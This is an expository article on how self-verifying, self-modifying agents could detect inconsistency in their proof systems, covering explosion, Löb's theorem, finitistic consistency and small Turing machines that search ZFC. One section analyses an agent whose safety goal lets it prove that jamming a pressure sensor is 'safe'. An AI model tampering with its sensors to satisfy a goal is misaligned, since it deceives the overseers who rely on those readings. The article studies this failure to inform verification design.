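# Detecting inconsistency in the proof systems of self-verifying and self-modifying agents

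## What it means for an agent's proof system to be inconsistent

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. It is inconsistent when it proves both a statement and its negation. Mathematicians began to worry seriously about inconsistency around 1900, when paradoxes appeared in early set theory, and in the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to prove that the axioms of mathematics were consistent. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 ended that hope in its original form. Working mathematicians carried on much as before. If a contradiction ever came up, people would notice it, argue about it and fix the axioms.

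A computer program that acts on whatever it can prove operates without such people. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a well-known design of this kind, a program that rewrites its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, studied a simpler, related design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They concede that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about the physical world by formal logic, but argue that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code and that a self-improving system would probably use it wherever it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version.

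### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent controls the valve on a chemical tank. One part of it, the suggester, proposes an action along with a purported proof that the action is safe. The suggester can be any program, however clever, and is not trusted. A second part, the verifier, checks the proof line by line. If the proof passes, the agent performs the action. If the proof has a gap, or if none arrives, the agent falls back on a default, which here is to change nothing.

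In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the statement to prove is that, after observation o, the expected utility of action a is at least that of the fallback. We write Safe(a) for the statement to prove in any given version.

The agent can also change itself by adding an axiom, replacing its axioms or installing a new proof checker. Each of these actions needs a proof of safety, just as opening the valve does. The changed agent is its successor. Soares (2014) points out in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that if the successor has the same two-part design, the parent must trust the soundness of the successor's verifier.

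The argument for building an agent this way is that it departs from the fallback action only when it has a proof that its action is at least as good. It therefore does at least as well as the fallback, provided that what it proves is true.

### Theories, proofs and proof checkers

Call the agent's theory T. Suppose that its axioms include "the pressure is below 5 bar" and "if the pressure is below 5 bar, then Safe(open)". One of its rules, modus ponens, leads from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". Then this is a proof in T:

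1. The pressure is below 5 bar. (axiom)
2. If the pressure is below 5 bar, then Safe(open). (axiom)
3. Safe(open). (modus ponens, lines 1 and 2)

A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A theorem is a statement that has a proof. There may be infinitely many axioms, as in Peano arithmetic (the standard theory of the whole numbers) and ZFC (the standard theory of sets). The agent only needs a program that can check whether a statement is an axiom.

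Given such a program, another program, called the proof checker or kernel, can check proofs. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for proofs with a test for theorems, which reasonably strong theories usually lack. The valve agent can always determine in finite time whether a given list is a proof of Safe(open). Determining whether any such list exists is much harder, and the agent has a suggester because a search for one may never end.

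### One contradiction licenses every action

Suppose that T proves both a statement φ and its negation, not-φ. The statement need not involve valves; it could be a claim about prime numbers. Let ψ be any statement.

1. φ (theorem of T)
2. not-φ (theorem of T)
3. φ or ψ (from line 1: if φ holds, then "φ or ψ" holds, whatever ψ is)
4. ψ (from lines 2 and 3: at least one of the two holds, and φ does not)

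Logicians call this the principle of explosion. It holds in classical logic, which both Peano arithmetic and ZFC use, and a correct checker for that logic will accept all four lines.

If ψ is Safe(open), the agent has a valid proof that opening the valve is safe, and if ψ is Safe(shut), it has a valid proof that shutting the valve is safe. The same four lines allow the agent to install a checker that accepts every string as a proof. T also proves that opening the valve is *not* safe, but this does not stop the agent, because it acts on proofs of safety and has no rule about proofs of danger. Adding a rule against actions proved dangerous would not help, because an inconsistent T also proves that every action is dangerous, so the rule would forbid them all.

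Once the suggester has proofs of φ and of not-φ, a proof that any given action is safe takes only two more lines.

An inconsistent agent's behaviour depends on which proof its search finds first. Schmidhuber's machine searches for a proof that switching to a new program brings higher utility than continuing with the old one. If its axioms are inconsistent, it can prove both this and the opposite for every candidate program. Fallenstein and Soares remark that an inconsistent machine "might verify any policy" if the suggester produces a proof that uses the inconsistency, and that the policy might even be the best one available. So an inconsistent agent may do no harm. If its suggester never produces such a proof, the agent may run for years on proofs that would still hold if the inconsistency were removed. Its good behaviour during those years would be weak evidence that its axioms are consistent.

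### Provability as a statement of arithmetic

An agent that considers changing its own proof system has to reason about proofs as well as produce them. Gödel showed how to do this in ordinary arithmetic. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, much as a computer file can be read as one long number. Checking a proof is then a calculation, which arithmetic can express as a formula. This formula holds of two numbers x and y exactly when x encodes a proof in T of the statement that y encodes.

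Adding "there is an x such that" to the front of this formula gives the provability predicate of T. It is usually written as a box, so □φ stands for "there is a proof in T of φ". □φ is a sentence about numbers that T itself may prove, refute or leave open. It is easily confused with the statement that T proves φ, which people make about T from outside.

Con(T) is the sentence "not □(0 = 1)", which expresses in arithmetic that T has no proof of a contradiction. The choice of 0 = 1 over any other contradiction is arbitrary, because a theory that proves one contradiction proves every sentence, by the principle of explosion.

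The valve agent needs the □ operator as soon as it reasons about a successor. The successor will open the valve if it finds a proof that opening is safe, so the parent must infer Safe(open) from □Safe(open). *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* (Grigoryan, 2026) identifies this as the step that Löb's theorem blocks when parent and successor use the same theory, unless the parent can already prove Safe(open) directly.

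### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. This definition depends only on the symbols, not on what the statements mean.

Soundness brings the meaning in. T is sound when all its theorems are true in the intended interpretation, where the number symbols stand for the ordinary whole numbers and "the valve" stands for this valve. If the axioms are true, then so are the theorems, because the rules lead only from truths to truths. McGill University's *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* relies on soundness in just this form. A sound theory is consistent, since φ and not-φ cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be full of falsehoods. (The word has a second use in logic. Course notes from NYU, for instance, reserve "sound" for theories whose theorems are true in every interpretation. No theory with an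 axiom about a particular valve could meet that standard.)

Σ1-soundness lies between soundness and consistency in strength. A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number for which this finite check succeeds". Examples are "this program halts" and "there is a proof of φ in T". A theory is Σ1-sound if it never proves a false sentence of this form. Every sound theory is therefore Σ1-sound, and every Σ1-sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including all false claims that a program halts.

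A theory can be consistent without being Σ1-sound. Let P be a program that runs forever, and suppose that T cannot prove that it does. If we add the axiom "P halts" to T, the enlarged theory is still consistent. For any particular number of steps, it can prove that P is still running after that many, yet it also proves that P eventually halts. Watching P will never expose the error, because P could always halt at a later step. If an agent had used this theory to prove that it is safe to keep the valve shut until P halts, it would keep the valve shut forever.

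Programs like P exist for every consistent T with a modest amount of arithmetic. One example is a program that searches T for a contradiction. T cannot prove that this search never ends, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

### Four faults that look alike from outside

Suppose the valve agent opens the valve when it should not have, and its log contains a proof of Safe(open) that its checker accepted. At least four things may have gone wrong.

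The axioms may be inconsistent. Schmidhuber gives a sample axiom for a 64-bit machine: the instruction pointer, a register that holds the address of the current instruction, goes up by one at each step, as long as there is no jump and the pointer has not reached its maximum, 2^64 − 1. Without the condition about the maximum, the axiom would imply that a pointer at 2^64 − 1 with no jump due moves to 2^64, while other axioms imply that 64 bits cannot hold so large a number. T can therefore prove that the pointer is never at its maximum with no jump due. This may well be false, but it leads to a contradiction only if T also proves that the pointer is in that state at some time.

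Contradictions can also enter through observation. One instruction of Schmidhuber's machine turns the current contents of a stretch of memory into a time-stamped theorem without deriving it. He cautions that some parts of memory change while they are being read. Two different readings with the same time stamp would produce a contradiction even if nothing was wrong with the axioms, so the instruction first checks that the stretch is stable and does nothing if it isn't. In all these cases the proof system contains a contradiction, so searching for one can reveal the fault.

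The axioms may instead be consistent but false. Suppose T has the axiom "the valve closes within one second of the command", but the real valve has rusted and takes ten seconds. The axiom describes a possible valve, so no search through the theorems will find a contradiction. If the agent observes that the valve is still open two seconds after the command and adds this to T, then T becomes inconsistent and a search can find the error. The agent can't test an axiom this way if it never measures what the axiom describes.

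Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite his machine carries out is globally optimal. The only condition he places on the axioms is that they are consistent. That seems too weak, unless "optimal" means optimal according to the axioms, because a consistent theory with a false axiom about the hardware can prove that a ruinous rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares ask for the stronger condition that the theorems be true.

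Even if T is sound, the checker, which is the program that implements T's rules, may have a bug. For example, it might apply modus ponens backwards, accepting "A" from "if A, then B" and "B". The statements "if 0 = 1, then 0 = 0" and "0 = 0" are both theorems of arithmetic, so this checker would accept 0 = 1. Schmidhuber writes that the nature of his machine's proof instructions makes it impossible to insert an incorrect theorem into a proof. That is true of the instructions as he specifies them, but a program that implements them can still have a bug.

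A search for contradictions will find the backwards rule only if it uses the faulty checker, because T is sound and a correct checker would accept no contradiction. If the search finds an accepted proof of 0 = 1, the error could be in the axioms or in the checker. A second, independently written checker can usually determine which, because it will reject the proof if the first checker was at fault and accept it if the axioms were. Even a search that uses the faulty checker will miss some bugs. If the only statement a checker wrongly accepts is Safe(open), and T neither proves nor refutes it, then the accepted statements contain no contradiction.

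Finally, the proof may be correct but the goal wrongly stated. Under another of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input reads "11". Suppose the designers wire this input to a pressure sensor, so that "11" means a safe tank, and define Safe(a) as "a brings at least as much reward as doing nothing". Jamming the sensor at "11" then counts as safe. The axioms and the theorem about jamming the sensor are true, and the checker works, but the definition of Safe(a) does not match what the designers meant by safe. Searching for contradictions cannot reveal this, and neither can better axioms about the tank or a better checker.

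### Three things that "complete" can mean

A logic is complete when every logical consequence of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A statement is a logical consequence if it is true in every interpretation that makes all the axioms true. Gödel proved in 1930 that first-order logic, which Peano arithmetic and ZFC use, is complete in this sense.

A theory is negation-complete when, for every statement φ in its language, it proves φ or not-φ. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory that has a checkable set of axioms and enough arithmetic. An inconsistent theory is trivially negation-complete because it proves both φ and not-φ for every φ.

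A theory is Σ1-complete when it proves every true halting claim. Even quite weak theories of arithmetic are Σ1-complete, because the record of a program's run can be turned into a proof that the program halts. Σ1-completeness is the converse of Σ1-soundness, which guarantees that every halting claim the theory proves is true. The claim that T contains a contradiction is itself a halting claim, about the program that searches T for one. So if T is Σ1-complete and inconsistent, it proves its own inconsistency, though by explosion it also proves Con(T).

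## What a search for contradictions can and cannot guarantee

A program that searches T for a contradiction, which we will call the detector, is easy to write. It goes through all strings of symbols in order of length and runs the proof checker on each one. If a string is a proof of 0 = 1, the detector prints it and stops. It is enough to look for 0 = 1 because an inconsistent theory proves every statement (the principle of explosion). An agent could run the detector in the background for as long as it relies on T.

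If T is inconsistent, the detector will stop. A proof of 0 = 1 is a finite string, and only finitely many strings are as short or shorter, so the detector reaches it after a finite number of checks.

If T is consistent and the checker has no bug, the detector raises no false alarms. It runs forever, because there is no proof of 0 = 1 to find.

The detector never reports that T is consistent. If it has run for a year without stopping, either T is consistent or its shortest contradiction is longer than the strings checked so far. Another year of searching rules out more strings but leaves the same two possibilities.

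Computer scientists call such a problem semi-decidable. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness* (Salehi, 2017) gives the standard definitions. A set is decidable if some program correctly answers yes or no for every input. It is semi-decidable if some program halts on the members of the set and runs forever on everything else. A set is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are semi-decidable. The detector, which can take any theory's axioms as input, shows that the set of inconsistent theories is semi-decidable.

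The valve agent keeps adding observations to T, so this design needs a small change. A string that fails as a proof because it cites a non-axiom may become valid once the agent adds that statement to T. The detector should therefore work in passes, checking all strings of length up to 1 against the current axioms, then all strings of length up to 2, and so on. If the axioms are inconsistent at some point and the agent removes none of them, a later pass will find a contradiction.

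### What the completeness theorem adds

The detector checks only symbols, but the agent's designers care whether the axioms could be true, meaning that some interpretation makes all of them true. Logicians call such an interpretation a model of the theory.

By Gödel's completeness theorem, a first-order theory T proves every sentence that is true in all its models. If T has no models, then 0 = 1 is true in all of them, because there are none in which it is false. So T proves 0 = 1, and the detector will find the proof. This holds even if T has infinitely many axioms, although the proof can use only finitely many of them.

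Consistency guarantees only that a theory has some model, which may be a strange one. Let c be the minute at which the pressure first drops below 5 bar, and suppose that the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic together with "c is a whole number", "c is not 0", "c is not 1", and so on without end. No ordinary whole number can be c. But any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, say those up to "c is not 1000", and they would all be true if the pressure first dropped below 5 bar at minute 1001, so no proof can reach a contradiction. By the completeness theorem, the theory therefore has a model. Its "whole numbers" include extra elements that come after all the ordinary ones, and c is one of these.

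Second-order logic can exclude such models. First-order logic quantifies over individual things, such as numbers or valves, and second-order logic also quantifies over sets of things. Under its full semantics, these include every set of things in the domain, even those that no formula defines. An axiom can then state that every set which contains 0, and which contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains all the whole numbers. This excludes the extra elements, so the theory about c has no model. Yet no contradiction can be derived from the theory, because the argument about finitely many axioms still applies, so the detector would run forever.

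Stronger rules of proof do not solve the problem. A single second-order sentence, A, can describe the ordinary whole numbers completely. For any statement φ of arithmetic, "A and φ" has no model exactly when φ is false. If some checkable proof system derived a contradiction from every second-order sentence without a model, a program could list all the false statements of arithmetic by listing the proofs. Negating these would give a list of all the true ones. Salehi derives from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no program can produce that list.

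A search for contradictions can also miss axioms that fail in every finite model, which may matter for an agent that reasons about a computer with a fixed memory. Consider the axioms "every memory cell has a next cell", "no two cells have the same next cell" and "the first cell is not the next cell of any cell". They are true of an endless row of cells, so the detector finds no contradiction, but they are not true of any finite memory. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no checkable proof system can detect every sentence that fails in all finite models. In this example, the designers could add an axiom that states the exact number of cells. The theory would then have no model of any size, so a contradiction would follow from its axioms.

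### No computable bound on the length of the search

The detector would be much more useful with a rule for when to stop searching. Suppose a computable function took the axioms of any theory and returned a number at least as large as the length of the theory's shortest proof of a contradiction, if one exists. An agent could then check every string up to that length and, if it found no such proof, conclude that the theory was consistent.

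No such function exists, because it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. For any program P, we can form a theory by adding the axiom "P never halts" to Peano arithmetic.

- If P halts, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, because it is Σ1-complete. This contradicts the new axiom, so the theory is inconsistent.
- If P never halts, all the axioms are true, so the theory is consistent.

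Deciding whether this theory is consistent therefore decides whether P halts. With f we could do this for every P.

For any given f, we can also construct an inconsistent theory whose contradictions are all too long for the search to find. Let P be a program that forms the theory "Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that P never halts" (there is a standard way to write programs that refer to their own code). P computes the value of f for this theory and checks all strings up to that length. If it finds a contradiction, it loops forever, and if it finds none, it halts. If P found a contradiction, it would never halt, so the axiom would be true and the theory would be consistent, which is impossible. So P finds none and halts. The axiom is therefore false, and Peano arithmetic can prove this, so the theory is inconsistent, but its shortest contradiction is longer than the limit given by f.

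These results are about a single method that works for every theory. For one fixed theory, a bound on the search trivially exists. If the theory is inconsistent, the length of its shortest contradiction is a bound, and if it is consistent, any number will do. Some program therefore prints a correct bound, though we may have no way of telling which one. So undecidability doesn't rule out settling the consistency of a particular theory by an argument specific to it.

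An agent that keeps adopting new theories is in a worse position, because it needs a test that it can apply to every candidate, including those its designers never saw. If it adopts every theory that survives a search up to length f, a suggester that knows f can propose the theory we just constructed. Using a larger f only changes which theory the suggester has to propose. The agent could instead restrict itself to a class of changes for which it has some other guarantee, but it would then reject many consistent theories.

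### Turing machines that search set theory

A detector for ZFC can be very small. Researchers measure its size by writing it as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step the machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and a table determines what it does next from that state and the symbol it reads. With two tape symbols, a machine with k states has a table of 2k entries.

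Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a 7,910-state machine that ZFC cannot prove runs forever, assuming that a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent. The machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by Harvey Friedman, which he found to be equivalent to the consistency of the stronger theory. They chose this design over a detector that lists everything ZFC proves because they expected the detector to need a huge number of states.

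The 7,910-state machine is a slightly unreliable detector of inconsistency in ZFC. It halts if ZFC is inconsistent, but it would also halt if only the stronger theory were inconsistent, so its halting would not prove that ZFC is inconsistent. The machine also depends on a result of Friedman's that, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, has no published proof.

Later machines search for a contradiction directly. BusyBeaverWiki's list includes the following.

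| States | Date | Found by | Formal verification listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | no |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | no |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | no |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira", using ChatGPT | yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | yes |
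| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | yes |

The last column matters because a machine squeezed into so few states is hard to read. Riebel's bachelor's thesis, which came out years after O'Rear's result, was the first careful write-up of it, according to Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*. In comments written when 432 was still the record, Ligocki and House accept that result but warn about bugs. House concludes that the machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, "assuming it has no bugs". The three smallest machines come with proofs in Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs.

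House also explains why O'Rear's and Wade's machines can leave out two of ZFC's axioms, regularity and choice. Suppose someone finds a contradiction in ZFC. We can translate the proof by restricting every "for all sets" and "there is a set" in it to Gödel's constructible sets. ZF, which is ZFC without choice, proves the translation of every ZFC axiom, so the translated proof yields a contradiction in ZF. A second translation, with another class of sets, removes regularity. The machines can therefore search the smaller theory and still find a contradiction if ZFC has one. An agent could use the same technique whenever it can translate the proofs of a new theory into those of an old one.

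None of this reduces the running time. Yedidia and Aaronson state that they ignored efficiency and tried only to reduce the number of states. The Busy Beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any k-state machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. If the 215-state machine is still running after BB(215) steps, it will never halt, which would prove that ZFC is consistent. But BB(k) grows faster than every computable function, for the same reason that f cannot exist. Yedidia and Aaronson give BB(4) as 107 and report that BB(6) is larger than 7.4 × 10^36,534. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215), because it could then prove its own consistency.

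### Blind listing and guided search

Suppose that T's language has 20 symbols. There are 20^14, or about 1.6 × 10^18, strings of length 14, and checking them all at 10^9 a second takes about 52 years. Fourteen symbols are hardly enough for two short lines of a proof, since "0=0→0=1" alone takes seven. Each further symbol multiplies the time by 20, so length 15 takes about a thousand years, and length 21 takes longer than the age of the universe. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could search strings fewer than five symbols longer.

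The detector can avoid most useless strings by starting from the axioms and applying the rules to everything it has derived so far, so that every line it produces is a theorem. But the number of theorems still grows very quickly with the number of steps, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to any contradiction.

A guided search tries promising proofs first. It might start with the axioms the agent added most recently, or look for two general claims that are hard to reconcile and try to derive a contradiction from them. Mathematicians and AI systems that look for proofs search this way. The guide can be unreliable, like the agent's suggester, because bad guidance wastes time but cannot produce a false alarm.

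Proofs of the same inconsistency can differ enormously in length. The lower bound on BB(6) means that some six-state machine halts after more than 7.4 × 10^36,534 steps. Adding the axiom "this machine never halts" to Peano arithmetic therefore makes it inconsistent. One proof of this writes out the machine's whole run, which no physical computer could store. The researchers who established the bound instead analysed the machine's behaviour to prove that it halts, and a formal version of their argument would refute the axiom in far less space. A blind search would find neither proof in any realistic time.

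Guided search can also miss a contradiction that blind listing would eventually find, if the guide never tries the right kind of proof. An agent can keep the detector's guarantee of eventually finding any contradiction by devoting a fixed share of its time, even one per cent, to blind listing. But the agent will almost certainly stop running before blind listing finds one, so the choice of guide matters more in practice.

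### Certificates up to a given length

Since the agent cannot establish Con(T) by searching, it might try to establish a weaker statement, Con_n(T), which is the statement that no proof in T of length at most n ends in a contradiction. Logicians call this finitistic consistency.

Con_n(T) could be nearly as good as Con(T) for an agent with limited memory. Suppose the agent never accepts a proof longer than a million symbols. If it accepted proofs of both φ and not-φ, joining them would give a proof of a contradiction little more than two million symbols long. So if Con_n(T) is true for n = 3,000,000, the agent never accepts both. (If it uses earlier theorems as premises in later proofs, it has to count the length of their proofs too.) Its theorems might still be false, but it would be safe from explosion.

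Each Con_n(T) is a finite claim, and if it is true, T can prove it by going through all strings up to length n. That proof would be exponentially long. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter ones. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews the answers for consistent theories with enough arithmetic to reason about proofs:

- Friedman proved a lower bound. T's shortest proof of Con_n(T) has length at least n^ε, for some constant ε greater than 0.
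- Pudlák proved an upper bound for a wide class of theories. T has a proof whose length is at most a polynomial in n.

For a proof system with a rule for naming objects, the lower bound rises to the order of n/log² n, which is almost proportional to n.

The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. Let δ(n) be a sentence stating that δ(n) has no proof in T of n or fewer symbols. If T had such a proof, T could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute δ(n) and give a contradiction only polynomially longer than n. So a consistent T has no proof of δ(n) with n or fewer symbols. T can formalize this reasoning and derive δ(n) from Con_m(T), where m is some fixed power of n. A very short proof of Con_m(T) would therefore give a proof of δ(n) with n or fewer symbols, which a consistent T cannot have.

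*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from this bound. A single general proof of Con(T) would give a proof of every Con_n(T) with only about log n more symbols, which are needed to write down n.

Pudlák's upper bound uses definitions of truth. T cannot define truth for all its own statements, but for each n it can define truth for those short enough to occur in a proof of length n. T then proves that the axioms among them are true, that the inference rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. So no proof of length at most n ends in 0 = 1.

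The agent gains little from this certificate if it doubts T, because T proves that an axiom is true by using that axiom. If T has the axiom "the valve closes within one second", it proves in a few lines that this axiom is true, whatever the real valve does. The same argument works if T is inconsistent. An inconsistent T proves Con_n(T) for every n, including those n for which it is false, so the agent cannot use a proof of Con_n(T) in T to determine whether T is consistent.

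If T is consistent, the length of its proofs of Con_n(T) must grow at least as fast as n^ε, so an agent that finds a proof shorter than this bound can conclude that T is inconsistent. Such short proofs exist in an inconsistent T because one contradiction yields Con_n(T) for any n in a few more lines, and the proofs barely grow as n increases.

A certificate from a different theory S can be good evidence if the agent has better reason to trust S than T. The obvious choice is a weaker theory, with fewer assumptions that could be wrong. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary sceptic who finds only such finite claims meaningful and asks for evidence that Peano arithmetic has no short contradiction. Pudlák and others conjecture that, in sufficiently weak theories, proofs that T has no contradiction of length up to n grow faster than any polynomial in n. If so, any proof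 we could show the sceptic would only exclude contradictions much shorter than the proof, and she might reasonably go on looking for longer ones. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Pudlák expects a proof to be extremely difficult because it would imply that P ≠ NP.

The same difficulty arises when an agent wants to use its present theory T to check a stronger one that it might adopt, such as T plus the axiom Con(T). *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs that this stronger theory is consistent up to n. If the conjecture holds, the agent can get polynomial-length proofs of this kind from T for T itself, where they are worthless as evidence, but not for the stronger theory.

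A stronger theory can provide a certificate for all n at once. *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10* (SnO2WMaN, 2025) announced that in October 2025 the Formalized Formal Logic project proved the consistency of ZFC in the proof assistant Lean 4. But if ZFC were inconsistent, Lean could also check the contradiction and prove that ZFC is inconsistent, so Lean's own theory would be inconsistent too. Someone who doubts ZFC therefore has at least as much reason to doubt Lean's theory.

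An exhaustive search up to length n avoids the problem because it relies only on the checker and the hardware. With 20 symbols and a billion checks a second, the search would take 52 years to establish Con_n(T) for n of about 14.

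## What a theory's own verdict on its consistency is worth

If an agent searching through the theorems of T finds a proof of Con(T), then T is inconsistent, provided that T extends Peano arithmetic (PA) and □ is its standard provability predicate. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A convenient way to prove it is to derive it from a more general theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

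### The derivability conditions

Löb's proof needs three facts about T and its provability predicate, which logicians call the derivability conditions. For all statements φ and ψ:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves "if □(if φ, then ψ), then (if □φ, then □ψ)".
3. T proves "if □φ, then □□φ".

The first condition holds because T is Σ1-complete, and □φ is a true Σ1 sentence whenever φ has a proof. For the second, joining a proof of "if φ, then ψ" to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line by modus ponens gives a proof of ψ. T only has to prove that two strings can always be joined, as Salehi points out.

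The third condition is that T itself proves the first. Logicians establish this by showing that T can prove its own Σ1-completeness. The proof is laborious, and Salehi remarks that few texts include it. Some weak theories do not meet all three conditions, and a later section covers theories that escape Gödel's theorem.

### Löb's theorem

None of the conditions leads from □φ back to φ. The statements that would do so, "if □φ, then φ" for each φ, make up the reflection schema. They are all true if T is sound, but Löb's theorem shows that T proves "if □φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ.

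The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "if □G, then φ". Now suppose that T proves "if □φ, then φ". Then T proves each of these lines:

1. If □φ, then φ. (assumption)
2. If G, then (if □G, then φ). (choice of G)
3. □(if G, then (if □G, then φ)). (line 2, first condition)
4. If □G, then (if □□G, then □φ). (line 3, second condition used twice)
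5. If □G, then □□G. (third condition)
6. If □G, then □φ. (lines 4 and 5)
7. If □G, then φ. (lines 6 and 1)
8. G. (line 7, choice of G)
9. □G. (line 8, first condition)
10. φ. (lines 7 and 9)

Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the statement "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is equivalent in T to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it proves 0 = 1.

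T can still prove reflection for one given proof. For any particular number m, T proves "if m encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If m does encode such a proof, T proves φ and therefore the whole statement. If it doesn't, T can prove this by a finite check, and the statement follows because its condition is false. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls this explicit reflection and credits Gödel with noticing it in 1938. An agent therefore needs the reflection schema to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, but not to rely on one it has.

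### What T can prove about itself

Suppose again that T extends PA and that Con(T) uses the standard provability predicate.

| If T is | does it prove Con(T)? | does it prove not-Con(T)? |
|---|---|---|
| consistent and Σ1-sound | no | no |
| consistent but not Σ1-sound | no | possibly |
| inconsistent | yes | yes |

The second column follows from Gödel's theorem and the principle of explosion. The third uses the fact that not-Con(T) is a Σ1 sentence. If a Σ1-sound T proved that sentence, the sentence would be true and T would be inconsistent.

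The "possibly" covers both theories that prove their own inconsistency and theories that do not. PA + not-Con(PA), discussed below, proves its own inconsistency. Adding the false axiom "PA proves not-Con(PA)" to PA instead gives a theory that is consistent but not Σ1-sound, and that does not prove its own inconsistency.

So if the agent finds a proof in T of Con(T), and its checker has no bug, then T is inconsistent. The agent can then produce a contradiction at once, because a program can follow the ten lines above to turn the proof of Con(T) into a proof of 0 = 1. A detector could therefore watch for Con(T) as well as for 0 = 1.

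The agent must check exactly which sentence has been proved. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives an example of a doctored predicate, under which a statement counts as provable if it has a proof and is not the statement 0 = 1. T easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, whether or not T is consistent. The new predicate fails the derivability conditions, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. A suggester could offer T's result as a proof of consistency, but it is not evidence for or against T's consistency.

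A proof in T of not-Con(T) is harder to interpret, because either T is inconsistent or it is consistent and has proved a falsehood. Running the detector would settle which is true only if T is inconsistent. The agent has good reason to stop relying on T in both cases, since even a consistent T that proves not-Con(T) makes false claims about which programs halt.

If the agent finds neither proof, it learns no more than it does from a detector that is still running.

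### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

Let U be PA + not-Con(PA), the theory we get by adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Assuming PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but U is consistent. If U proved a contradiction, PA could refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

U also proves not-Con(U). Its extra axiom is the statement that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. Every axiom of PA is an axiom of U, and U can prove this, so U proves that the supposed proof is also a proof in U.

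U proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. But it also proves that 0 doesn't encode one, that 1 doesn't, and so on for every particular number, because each claim needs only a finite check. Similarly, U proves that any such proof is longer than a million symbols, or than any other specific length.

Since U is consistent, it has a model. The number that "encodes" the contradiction in that model must be one of the extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers, like the minute c in the earlier tank-pressure example. Grobner proves this for T + not-Con(T), where T is any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. An extra element doesn't correspond to any finite string, so nobody can write the contradiction down.

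Suppose the valve agent adopted T + not-Con(T), where T is consistent. The new theory proves that it has a proof of 0 = 1 and therefore, by explosion, a proof of every statement. So it proves both □Safe(open) and □Safe(shut), where □ now means provability in the new theory. This does no immediate harm if the agent insists on a proof of Safe(open) itself, because the new theory proves reflection for a statement only if it already proves that statement. But an agent might save time by accepting a proof of □Safe(open) instead. It would then open the valve, shut it or do anything else, even though its theory is consistent. The shortcut is safe only if the theory is Σ1-sound, which guarantees that a proof of Safe(open) exists whenever the theory proves □Safe(open).

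### Artemov's series of separate statements

Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. Real proofs are finite, so ordinary numbers encode them, but the "for all x" in Con(PA) also covers the extra elements in non-standard models, which encode no real proofs. He therefore replaces Con(PA) with an infinite series of statements C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., where C(n) states that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

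If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by a finite check. Artemov asks for more than this, namely a single finite object that takes care of the whole series. He calls it a selector proof, and it has two parts:

- The selector is a program that takes any n and returns a proof in PA of C(n).
- The verifier is a proof in PA that the selector succeeds for every n.

His selector works like the argument for Pudlák's upper bound. Given a derivation D, it picks a definition of truth that covers all the formulas in D and uses it to prove in PA that 0 = 1 is not a line of D. No single definition in PA covers all derivations, so the selector needs a new one as the formulas become more complex.

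Artemov argues that mathematicians accept proofs of this kind all the time. For example, to show that PA proves "if X, then not-not-X" for every formula X, a textbook gives a recipe that produces a proof for any given X. He also finds the idea in Hilbert, who wanted an operation that applies to any derivation and a proof that the operation always works.

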